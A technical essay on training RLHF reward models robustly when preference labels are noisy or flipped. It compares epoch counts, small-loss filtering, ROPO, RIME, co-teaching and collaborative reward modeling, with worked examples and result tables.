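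*A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF makes responses longer, also found little harm in extra epochs. Its researchers usually trained reward models for one or two epochs, stopping when accuracy on held-out pairs no longer rose. In a separate analysis they trained for five epochs and accuracy did not fall significantly, but they did not use those reward models to train a policy.

These reports disagree partly because some measure accuracy and others measure loss. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 on those pairs and −1 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.61. If another epoch triples every margin, the accuracy stays the same, but the average loss rises to 0.95 because the loss on a wrongly ordered pair grows with the size of its margin. That is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. The InstructGPT paper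 reports a similar result for a different stage of training, in which OpenAI trained language models on human-written responses. These models overfitted after one epoch by validation loss, yet more epochs improved both their reward scores and people's ratings of them.

Inflated margins matter for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N, as is true of the shrunken margins that flipped labels cause. A developer can compensate by raising the penalty on the policy's drift, but only if all the margins have grown by about the same factor, and memorization would probably inflate some much more than others.

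Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, measured loss. They took the prompts and responses in HH-RLHF and had a 6-billion-parameter reward model relabel them, drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. The smaller models started to overfit after one to two epochs. No labels were flipped, since each was a faithful draw from the 6-billion-parameter model's preferences, so random disagreement between labels on close pairs is enough to make repeated training worsen the loss.

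For full fine-tuning at a high learning rate, one epoch is the safer choice. With LoRA or a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, two epochs are worth trying, but the evidence for three is weak. Comparing separate runs is better than comparing checkpoints from each epoch of one long run, because learning rates often decline over the whole run. After one epoch of a three-epoch run, the rate is still high, so the checkpoint may be worse than a model from a run designed to last one epoch.

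### A theorem about one gradient step

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also give a theoretical reason why brief training can work. In their simplified setting there are K options and no prompts, and the reward model is just a table with one score per option. All the scores start out equal. For an option a, let n₊(a) be the number of comparisons it wins and n₋(a) the number it loses. The theorem gives the difference between the scores r̂ of any two options after one gradient step on all the data:

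r̂(a) − r̂(a′) = α · [(n₊(a) − n₋(a)) − (n₊(a′) − n₋(a′))],

where α is the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it. The reason is simple. When all scores are equal, every predicted probability is ½, so every comparison pushes its winner up and its loser down by the same amount. The first step therefore just counts wins minus losses.

The paper's main example has three options. The first has a true score of 1, and the other two have a true score of 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first option wins each comparison with probability 0.73, so the third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins and training continues to convergence, its margin over the first option grows without limit, because a larger margin always makes that one result more probable. A policy trained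 on these scores would then choose the wrong option.

After one gradient step, by contrast, the first option is still far ahead. It has typically won 731 comparisons and lost 270, a balance of +461, while the second option has a balance of −462 and the third has +1. The misleading label has little effect because it counts as only one vote, and the same would be true of a flipped label.

However, counting votes favors options that appear in more comparisons. An option that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has a balance (wins minus losses) of +20, while one that wins 9 of 10 has only +8, so the first step ranks the first option higher even though the second wins a larger share of its comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao see this as useful caution about options with little data. But it could also make a reward model undervalue good responses of an unusual kind, much as BERT failed to learn rare classes.

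The theorem describes a much simpler setting than the training of a real reward model. One epoch on the 270,000 Tulu pairs takes about 2,100 steps with batches of 128, and the scores are no longer equal after the first step. A neural network also does not store a separate score for each response, so an update on one response changes the scores of others. Most responses appear in only one or a few pairs, so each has few labels to count unless the network treats similar responses alike. The theorem illustrates how stopping early can limit the influence of a single label, but it does not imply that one epoch is the right amount of training. The paper's own method, iterative data smoothing, trains for longer while gradually replacing the labels with the model's predictions.

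### What a single pass leaves for the techniques

The experiments above did not test the four techniques from classification, so their prospects in one-epoch training are a matter of reasoning.

Small-loss selection benefits somewhat from training for a single epoch, because the model hasn't yet memorized a pair's flipped label when the pair's loss is computed. In later epochs, memorization can lower that loss and make the label look correct. The sharp drops in loss that Verhoeven and colleagues observed suggest that this begins in the second epoch. The benefit is smaller when the responses have already appeared in other pairs, as with the misranked summary D, which is another reason to keep all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch.

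The model used to judge the labels is still being trained. At the start of the epoch, its scoring layer has random weights, so its losses carry no information about which labels are wrong. Even later, a typical reward model is only moderately accurate. Suppose it identifies the better response 70% of the time and the flip rate is 10%. Out of 100 labels, it will disagree with 7 of the 10 flipped ones and 27 of the 90 correct ones, so only about a fifth of the labels it disagrees with are flipped. At 90% accuracy, the share would rise to half.

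The model scoring the pairs also changes during the epoch, so a loss of 1.0 means something different in the first thousand pairs than in the last thousand. Comparing losses within a batch avoids this. Alternatively, a developer can train a model on part of the data and use it to score the rest, so that the scoring model is fully trained but has not memorized the labels it scores. This requires at least one extra training run. In Verhoeven and colleagues' study, the five models that had not trained on a given pair could be used to score it.

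Training for a single epoch removes part of the problem that co-teaching uses a second network to solve. A network that selects its own data can choose the same mislabelled pair in many epochs and fit the wrong label more closely each time, but in one epoch it can choose each pair only once. Its mistakes can still influence later choices, for instance if it begins to favour long responses and then discards the pairs that would have corrected this. A second network may not correct these mistakes, since two reward models that start from the same pretrained language model may share many of them.

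Early-learning regularization has no earlier predictions to use in a single epoch. With a second epoch, each pair would have exactly one earlier prediction. That prediction would be free of memorization, but for pairs near the start of the first epoch, it would come from a model that had learned almost nothing.

Loss correction is the least affected by the number of epochs, because it needs only the flip rate ε and no training history. It replaces the model's probability p = σ(Δ) in the loss with the flip formula, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). While the margins are close to zero, this multiplies every update by about 1 − 2ε, which is the same as lowering the learning rate slightly. The correction begins to treat suspicious labels differently only once some margins are large, which may happen late or hardly at all in a short run at a low learning rate.

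## Selecting low-loss pairs with one model

Small-loss selection adds one step to ordinary training: before each update, it discards the pairs in the batch with the highest losses. The developer first trains on all the pairs for a while, so that the losses become informative. After this warm-up, every update follows the same procedure:

1. Score both responses in each pair and compute the losses.
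2. Rank the pairs by loss.
3. Keep a fixed fraction with the lowest losses, such as 80%.
4. Update the model on the pairs kept.

The model scores each pair once per epoch, so it can keep a previously discarded pair only if training runs for more than one epoch.

### Keeping four pairs out of six

Suppose a batch contains six pairs with the margins below. The slope column shows how strongly each pair affects the scores during training. The last column applies Bayes' rule with a flip rate of 20%, on the optimistic assumption that the model's scores exactly match the preferences of careful annotators.

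| Margin | Loss | Size of slope | Chance that the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 18% |
| −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 23% |
| −1.8 | 1.95 | 0.86 | 60% |

Keeping four pairs drops the two with margins of −0.2 and −1.8. The label at −1.8 is more likely flipped than not, so dropping it makes sense. The pair at −0.2 is a near-tie on which careful annotators would split 55 to 45, and its label probably reflects the annotator's actual preference. That label is hardly more suspect than the one at 0.1, which is kept.

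The two dropped pairs are a third of the batch but account for 54% of the total slope. If their labels are right, they are the pairs the model could have learned the most from.

The procedure also drops a fixed fraction of each batch, although the number of flipped labels varies between batches. With a flip rate of 20%, about a quarter of six-pair batches would contain no flipped labels, and the procedure would still drop two pairs from each. Larger batches reduce this problem.

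### Why flipped pairs are hard to pick out

Liang and colleagues proved how accurate a model must be before its losses reliably separate right labels from wrong ones. They count a label as right if it names the response that most careful annotators prefer, so an honest minority vote counts as wrong. Take one pair with a right label and another with a wrong one, and let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of careful annotators who prefer the better response in each. Let δ be the most by which the model's probabilities for these pairs differ from those of a model that fits the flipped data perfectly. The first pair is certain to have the lower loss only if

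δ < ((1 − 2ε)/2) · (P₁ + P₂ − 1).

The formula follows from how flips pull preferences towards an even split. Suppose the flip rate ε is 30% and both pairs have P = 0.6. A perfectly fitted model gives the right label a probability of 0.54 and the wrong one 0.46. Errors of 4 percentage points on each pair, in opposite directions, are enough to close this 8-point gap. If both pairs have P = 0.95, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32, and the model can be off by up to 18 points on each pair. For two-class photographs whose labels nobody disputes, the limit would be 20.

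This is a worst-case guarantee, so a model outside the limit may still rank many pairs correctly. But a reward model partway through its only epoch is unlikely to be within 4 points on most near-ties.

Even a perfect model would not solve the problem. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, considered a judge who knows the true margin d of a pair and must decide from one label whether that label is flipped. If flipped and faithful labels are equally common, the judge has at least a 1/(1 + e^|d|) chance of being wrong. This minimum is 43% for a margin of 0.3, 12% for a margin of 2 and 0.7% for a margin of 5. Finding every flipped label among n pairs requires margins of roughly log n, or about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. Real preference data contain many near-ties, so selection can at best find the flips on clear pairs.

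### ROPO: a changed loss and repeated filtering

Liang and colleagues built their method, ROPO (robust preference optimization), on DPO. Since DPO's implicit scores also give each pair a margin, the same loss could train a reward model. It adds a second term to the usual one:

loss = c · [−log σ(Δ) + α σ(−Δ)], with c = 4α/(1 + α)².

Under the ordinary loss, the most suspect labels, those that contradict the model most strongly, have the most influence on training. With ROPO's loss and α = 14, the value used in the main experiments, the slope peaks at 1 for a margin of about −0.14. It falls to 0.64 at −1.8 and 0.27 at −5, compared with 0.86 and 0.99 under the ordinary loss. Near-ties therefore have the most influence under ROPO, and labels that strongly contradict the model have less.

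The new loss still falls steadily as the margin grows, so for any given set of scores it ranks the pairs in the same order as the ordinary loss. It can improve selection only by training the model to produce different scores. The added term is lowest on average when the model gives a probability of 1 to whichever response most labels favour. With that term alone, the model's probability could be up to 50 percentage points from the optimum and still separate right labels from wrong ones. But the term pushes a 55–45 preference towards certainty just as it does a 95–5 preference. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary loss partly because its softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

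ROPO alternates between training on the current selection and choosing a new one by dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. Because dropping a pair may remove an important prompt, the language model writes three new responses to each discarded prompt. ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two original responses, assumes the original is better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

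Liang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and a set of summary comparisons to test how well losses identify flipped labels. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, 60% had deliberately flipped labels when the model was trained with ROPO, compared with about 34% for DPO. Even at the 60% rate, dropping these pairs would leave many errors. If 40 of every 100 labels were flipped, it would remove 12 flipped labels and leave 28 among the remaining 80 pairs.

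On the same task with 20% of the labels flipped, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. ROPO's win rate rose from 58% after one epoch to 78% after three, while DPO's fell from 42% to 39%. ROPO therefore gained a lot from repeated passes over the data, but most reward models are trained for only one.

An experiment with Mistral-7B added ROPO's components one at a time. The figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

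| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Changed loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Changed loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Changed loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The changed loss helped more than filtering in both columns with added flips, although the paper calls filtering the most effective component. At 40% added flips, the changed loss added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. Without added flips, filtering made almost no difference.

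These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper. In the version published in 2025, Liang and colleagues report that ROPO also beat every baseline in four more realistic noise settings. ROPO has become a baseline for newer methods, including some in which several models choose data for each other.

### RIME: thresholds for keeping and relabelling

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed fraction with two thresholds on the loss. Its experiments used simulated robots, with a small reward model trained on comparisons of short clips of movement. A script picked the clip with the higher true reward and then flipped a set share of the labels at random. These flips are easier to find than wrong labels in preferences between responses, where an annotator may sincerely disagree with the majority.

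The lower threshold rests on a bound. Suppose that no correctly labelled pair has a loss above ρ. The model then gives every correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the opposite label. A flipped pair must therefore have a loss of at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.1, flipped pairs have losses of at least 2.35, and any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates the groups perfectly. If ρ is 0.3, this lower bound falls to 1.35. At ρ = log 2, or about 0.69, the bound equals ρ, leaving no gap. A loss of log 2 corresponds to a margin of zero, so the bound separates the groups only if the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly.

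The batch of six fails this test if the label at −0.2 is correct, because ρ is then at least 0.80 and a flipped pair could have a loss as low as 0.60, which is lower than the loss of a pair that the fixed fraction kept.

In practice, RIME sets ρ to the highest loss among the pairs it used in the last update, then adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses as a tolerance. The multiple shrinks from 3 to 1 during training, so RIME discards fewer pairs early on. The threshold settled at 0.97 on a walking task and at 0.71 on a button-pressing task. A pair's loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, when the model's ranking agrees with the label, so on the button-pressing task RIME ended up keeping the pairs where the two agreed and few others.

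If a pair's loss is above the upper threshold of 3 log 10, or about 6.9, the model gives its label a probability below 0.1%, so RIME reverses the label and trains on the pair. RIME leaves out pairs between the two thresholds for that round and checks them again in the next one.

A developer can't simply copy the upper threshold of 6.9. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the best-fitting margins never exceed about 1.4, so even the clearest flipped label has a loss of only 1.6 and no label would exceed the threshold. RIME's reward model can reach much larger margins because it trains on filtered labels for many epochs (150 to 200 on the walking task) and adds up the reward over the 50 steps of a clip.

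The last component is a warm start. Before RIME collects any labels, the robot explores and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains its reward model to predict that bonus, so the model is no longer random when selection begins.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with other techniques at a flip rate of 30%. All of them built on PEBBLE, a method that trains robots from comparisons and does nothing about noise. The first two columns of results give the total reward and the last two the percentage of successful attempts:

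| Technique | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28 | 4 |
| Robust loss: mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71 | 18 |
| Robust loss: t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36 | 20 |
| Dropping high-loss pairs | 572 | 295 | 74 | 38 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80 | 59 |

Label smoothing sets the target probability slightly below 1, and it hardly helped. The two robust losses limit a label's influence on training when the model strongly disagrees with it. One of them, mean absolute error, equals ROPO's added term up to a constant factor. The fifth technique drops the highest-loss pairs, gradually raising the share dropped to 30%, the true flip rate. It beat both robust losses on every task.

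RIME came first throughout, but its thresholds may not be the reason. Without the warm start, it scored 457 on Walker and 65% on the button task, lower than simply dropping high-loss pairs. This suggests that a good starting model mattered at least as much as the selection rule, though the results varied too widely between runs to prove that the thresholds are worse.

The team also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels, nearly 40% of which contradicted a reward function written by experts. The robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. But in tests with simulated labeling errors, RIME failed on one task with 40% of labels flipped and on another with 45%, even with ten times as many labels. The students' errors may have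 been less harmful because they fell mostly on similar clips, or because some were reasonable disagreements with the experts' function.

### What later tests found

Random flips were a favourable test for RIME. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with errors that depended on the pair. In one condition, they flipped the labels on the pairs that the reward model scored most closely. A pair with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of 0.64, and flipping its label raises the loss only to 0.74, so a loss threshold is unlikely to catch the error. On the Cheetah task with 30% of labels flipped, RIME's total reward was 473 with random flips and 182 with flips on close pairs. With 40% flipped, the totals were 309 and 2.

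The results varied by task. On Walker, RIME handled flips on close pairs about as well as random flips, and often better. Errors on near-ties can also be fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model labeled pairs for a pole-balancing task, 46% of its labels were wrong, mostly on nearly identical images. The agent still learned far more than it did when the same share of labels was flipped at random.

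Li and colleagues also flipped labels on pairs that the model already predicted wrongly. The flipped labels match the model's predictions, so these pairs have low losses and the filter keeps them. At a flip rate of 30%, this cut the reward on the Quadruped task from 313 to 85, though on Walker such flips did less harm than random ones. The researchers call this condition hypothetical, because choosing the pairs requires knowing the true labels. However, something similar can happen naturally when annotators and a reward model both favour long answers.

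Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three methods that do nothing about noise. RIME came first in about 6% of settings on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first about 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that on Cheetah and somewhat better on the other two tasks.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested the simple form of small-loss selection, in which a model trains on its own low-loss pairs, on the Hammer task with 40% of labels flipped. The model did better than one trained with no filter, but worse than models that selected pairs for one another.

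### Dropping or relabelling

Relabelling a pair requires more certainty than dropping it, because dropping a correctly labelled pair removes one correct label, while relabelling it also adds a flipped one. In the batch of six, the most suspect label has a 60% chance of being flipped, so reversing it would still leave a 40% chance of a wrong label.

The best evidence for relabelling real preferences between responses comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each pair. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels. A new reward model trained only on the lowest-scoring pairs did worse than random guessing on validation data, but reversing the labels on those pairs made them useful.

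On validation pairs, the researchers compared the original labels with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54% in a group with margins near zero and 96% in the 500 pairs with the highest. If GPT-4 is right, reversing the labels in the lowest group would correct about five errors for every one it introduced, while reversing those near zero would introduce about as many as it corrected. However, GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, which would make the lowest group look more mislabelled than it is. The margins were also averaged over ten models, which makes them more reliable than the score of one model partway through training.

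RIME's results also support relabelling, but only in addition to dropping. On the button task with 30% flips, the warm start alone gave a success rate of 26%. Adding relabelling raised it to 35%, adding the lower threshold instead raised it to 51%, and adding both raised it to 80%.

For pairs that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, a developer has other options:

- *Ask a person.* *Preference VLM* (2025) uses RIME's two thresholds on labels from a vision-language model and sends a sample of the pairs between them to human annotators.
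- *Reduce the weight.* *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is right and weights the pair accordingly. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust, ½ means the pair has no effect and 0 means a reversed label. Most labels keep a weight of exactly 1. In their language-model experiments, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.
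- *Use the responses differently.* Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that pairs with similar quality ratings harmed DPO. They improved the language model when it learned to imitate the preferred response instead.

A reward model can't use the last option because it doesn't write responses. That option also doesn't show that near-tie labels are informative, because imitating either of two good responses might have helped. For a reward model, keeping near-ties at full or reduced weight is usually safer than dropping them, since a faithful near-tie label stops the model from learning too large a margin.

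### Choosing the settings

Liang and colleagues compared dropping 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs and got better results with 20% or 30%. They recommend 20%, but note that a fixed share can remove too much or too little when the flip rate is unknown. Huang and colleagues kept between 50% and 65% of pairs when 40% of labels were flipped. Performance could be worse at either end of that range. They suggest keeping a share equal to the estimated share of correct labels.

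An estimate of the flip rate works better as a maximum for the share of pairs to drop, because dropping more is certain to remove correct labels. The share should be lower when the reward model is only moderately accurate, because most of the labels that contradict it may be correct.

Selection also requires most labels to be right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels in two robot-hand datasets contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time. A model that learned the majority pattern in those datasets would have low loss on the wrong labels, so selection would keep them.

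The evidence favours a gradual warm-up. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on the walking task, RIME's changing threshold earned a total reward of 741, compared with 468 for the best fixed threshold. They recommend reducing the early tolerance to its minimum within the first third to half of training. In a single epoch, a warm-up that long would leave many labels unfiltered. If selection started after a third of the data and then dropped 20% of the remaining pairs, it would remove only 13% of the dataset.

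### When a model confirms its own errors

Suppose every label in a dataset is right and the longer response is better in 70% of the pairs. A reward model that has learned only to favour length will have its highest losses on the other 30%. If the developer drops those pairs, the longer response wins in all the remaining data. The model's accuracy on its training pairs rises from 70% to 100%, but the dropped pairs were the only ones that could have corrected its preference for length.

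ROPO's convergence proof does not rule this out. Liang and colleagues showed that neither training nor filtering can raise the average loss on the kept pairs, so alternating between them eventually converges. But the pairs that are easiest to fit don't necessarily have correct labels, and the length-only selection would have a very low average loss. Li and colleagues saw what may be a related failure in SURF, a method that creates extra labels from its own reward model's predictions. SURF often performed worst of the four methods they compared, and they suggest that it amplified errors in the original labels.

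Rising accuracy on the kept pairs is therefore not evidence that selection works. It is a warning sign if accuracy on unfiltered held-out pairs stays flat or falls. Another warning sign is that the dropped pairs have something in common, such as a short preferred response, a refusal or an unusual topic. Short preferred responses and refusals are especially worth checking for, because Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models generally favour long, compliant responses.

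With a fixed threshold, the share of dropped pairs may also keep growing. Luo and colleagues explain that margins widen during training, and reducing the weight of contradicted labels widens them further, so more pairs cross the threshold. They avoid this by dividing the margins by a measure of their spread before applying the threshold. Dropping a fixed fraction of pairs also keeps the share from growing, but it can still remove the wrong pairs. The most direct check is to have an expert relabel a random sample of the dropped pairs without seeing the original labels. If the expert agrees with most of the original labels on clear pairs, the filter is removing correct labels that the model has not yet learned to predict.

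## Letting two or three reward models choose each other's data

A reward model that filters its own training pairs tends to drop the labels that could correct its mistakes. Co-teaching is meant to prevent this by training two models at once and having each select the other's data. Collaborative reward modeling applies this idea to comparisons with two language reward models, and TREND does so with three small reward models for simulated robots.

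### The co-teaching procedure

Han and colleagues start with two networks that have the same architecture but different random weights. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the fraction R of examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. The networks swap their picks.
4. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one picked.

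After T epochs, the fraction kept is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/Tₖ, 1),

where τ is the share of examples to drop in the end, normally the estimated flip rate, and Tₖ is the number of epochs it takes to reach that share. Han and colleagues set Tₖ to 10. With a flip rate of 40%, the networks keep everything in the first epoch, 80% after five epochs and 60% from the tenth epoch on. The slow start relies on early learning. A reward model trained for one epoch would finish before this schedule dropped anything, so it needs a schedule that counts steps instead of epochs.

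On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with ordinary training and with a version of MentorNet, in which a single network trains on its own low-loss examples. The figures are test accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Self-selection | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
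| 45%, always the same wrong class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

The last row most resembles preference comparisons. Each true class can be mislabeled as only one other class, so the right label leads by 55% to 45%, as in a preference dataset with a flip rate of 45%. Exchanging data beat self-selection by more than 14 points in that row and by two or three points in the others.

### What the exchange changes

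When two networks choose training data for each other, a mistake in one network's selection goes to the other network, which may not make the same mistake, instead of straight back into the first.

A small example shows how much depends on that last condition. Take 1,000 comparisons with a flip rate of 20% and two reward models, A and B, that each rank 200 of the pairs wrongly. Suppose that a model drops every pair whose label contradicts its own ranking. Among the 200 pairs that A ranks wrongly, 160 have the right label, which could correct A, and 40 have a flipped label, which confirms A's mistake. The table shows how many of each kind A trains on:

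| Who selects A's data | Labels that correct A | Labels that confirm A's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 0 | 40 |
| B, with the same mistakes as A | 0 | 40 |
| B, sharing half of A's mistakes | 80 | 20 |
| B, with mistakes unrelated to A's | 128 | 8 |

B passes 40 flipped labels to A, as many as A would have kept on its own. But if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 32 of those 40 fall on pairs that A already ranks correctly, where plenty of correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh them. The larger benefit is that A also trains on 128 correct labels it would have thrown away.

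### Why two reward models may be too alike

Even networks that start out different can become alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on MNIST with co-teaching and found that their predicted probabilities grew closer as training went on. Once two networks agree on nearly everything, each picks the examples the other would have picked for itself, so co-teaching amounts to self-selection.

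Reward models start out much more alike than those networks. Developers usually copy the weights of one pretrained language model and give each copy a new scoring layer with random weights, so only that layer differs at the start. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes an ensemble built this way, in which each model also trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The ensemble gave poor results, and its developers suspected the shared pretrained model was the cause.

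Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version into a reward model five times. The accuracy of the 25 reward models of each size varied by less than a point on held-out comparisons, but differences appeared when one model picked the best of many responses and the others scored its pick. Models from the same pretraining run rated the pick too highly, while models from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

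*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a different kind of task. Seven pretrained models were fine-tuned 14 times each, and for most of them the fine-tuning seed changed the results much less than the pretraining seed did.

Two reward models trained from the same checkpoint therefore probably share many of their mistakes, as in the middle rows of the table above. Pretraining them separately reduces this overlap but does not eliminate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models from different pretraining runs, policies could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared, such as a preference for formulaic answer formats.

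Yu and colleagues kept their two networks different from each other by training only on examples where their predictions differ. With half the labels wrong on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2%. The rule looks less suitable for comparisons, because two decent reward models usually agree on a clear pair, and the rule would then drop the pair whether its label was right or flipped. Most of the remaining pairs would be near-ties. The rule can also fail on real errors in image labels. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists results for a million clothing photographs from shopping websites. Ordinary training reached 67.2%, co-teaching 69.2% and Yu and colleagues' version 59.3%.

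Co-teaching has had mixed results with pretrained language models. In *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels* (2022), it beat ordinary BERT on film reviews, a two-class task, with 45% of the labels flipped, but did worse than BERT on news topics with 70% of the labels wrong. For reward models, Pan and colleagues found in a benchmark that co-teaching reduced the error only slightly.

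### Collaborative reward modeling

The fullest test of co-teaching on preferences between responses comes from Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They began by training a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and recording the loss of each pair in every epoch. They describe three kinds of pair:

- *Robust pairs* have a low loss that changes little between epochs.
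- *Non-robust pairs* have a high loss, and the model usually ranks them against their label.
- *Ambiguous pairs* have a loss that swings widely, and the model's ranking is close to random.

In one non-robust pair, the prompt asks how to steal a neighbour's jewelry, and the response labelled as better suggests smashing a window, while the other declines to give advice. In one ambiguous pair, both responses are long, reasonable answers about making pizza at home. These examples resemble a flipped label and a near-tie, but the groups are much broader. For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues defined the robust group as the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss and the non-robust group as the other half. The ambiguous group was the half with the most variable loss, so it overlaps with both. The non-robust half must contain many correct labels that are hard to learn. Even so, a reward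 model trained only on the robust half led to a better policy than one trained on all the data.

This analysis requires several epochs of training before selection can start. Collaborative reward modeling (CRM), which Zhang and colleagues built on it, selects pairs during training instead. Two reward models swap their low-loss pairs within each batch, as in co-teaching. Before each epoch, CRM also sorts the whole dataset by margin, so that training moves from pairs that are easy for the models to harder ones. The sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level, because a much weaker model would select the other's data poorly.

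The sorting may interfere with the filter. If 40% of the labels are flipped, each randomly mixed batch would contain about that share, and the filter could concentrate on those labels. After sorting by an informative model, the early batches contain mostly correct labels and the last ones mostly flipped labels. The filter drops the same fraction of every batch, so it discards good pairs early in the epoch and keeps most of the flipped ones at the end. The published procedure has no reshuffling step to prevent this. It also puts the most doubtful labels last, whereas Cohere deliberately finished training on its best ones.

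### Results with flipped labels

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared CRM with four alternatives. Three of them change the loss: cDPO smooths the labels, rDPO corrects for a known flip rate, and ROPO reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF:

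| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| cDPO | 69.8 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| rDPO | 74.0 | 69.2 | 62.8 |
| ROPO | 72.5 | 72.9 | 51.3 |
| CRM | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, CRM scored 74.36 and ordinary training scored 64.42. All three modified losses did worse than ordinary training. CRM's lead was about as large without added flips, so removing the added flips can't explain most of the lead. HH-RLHF already contains many doubtful labels, and CRM may have gained by dropping those. Results on Skywork, a more carefully selected dataset, fit this explanation. CRM led there by only 2.3 points without added flips and by about 9 points with 20% or 40% of labels flipped.

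The overall score also hides large differences between types of question. These are the results by category for HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped:

| Category | Ordinary training | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| Hard chat | 44.1 | 34.9 |
| Safety | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning | 72.5 | 86.2 |

CRM gained mostly on reasoning and lost nearly ten points on hard chat, where random guessing would score 50. If all four categories counted equally, its lead would be 1.5 points instead of 9.9. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, CRM led by about 4 points with no added label flips or with 20% of labels flipped, but by only 1.1 points with 40% flipped. Those test pairs also contain errors, which may hide part of the gain.

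The safety results after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, are more worrying. With no added flips, CRM scored 56.3 on safety and ordinary training scored 68.7. With 20% of the labels flipped, the scores were 57.3 and 76.5. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why CRM scored lower. Both models may have favoured compliant answers and so dropped pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal. Exchanging data can't prevent that if the two models share the bias.

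The baseline figure of 66.5 in the table is also doubtful. The category scores for ordinary training on HH-RLHF without flips exactly match those for ordinary training on UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. This does not cast doubt on the comparison at 40% flips.

### Is it the exchange that helps?

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of CRM to see what each contributed, again using HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped:

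| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.42 |
| Self-selection instead of exchange | 67.56 |
| Exchange without the ordering | 72.25 |
| Full CRM | 74.36 |

Self-selection produced about a third of the total gain. Having the models choose each other's data instead added 6.8 points. This is the best evidence so far that confirmation bias matters when language reward models filter their own data. The ordering added about 2 points, despite the problem described above, but that is a small difference given how much reward models can vary between runs.

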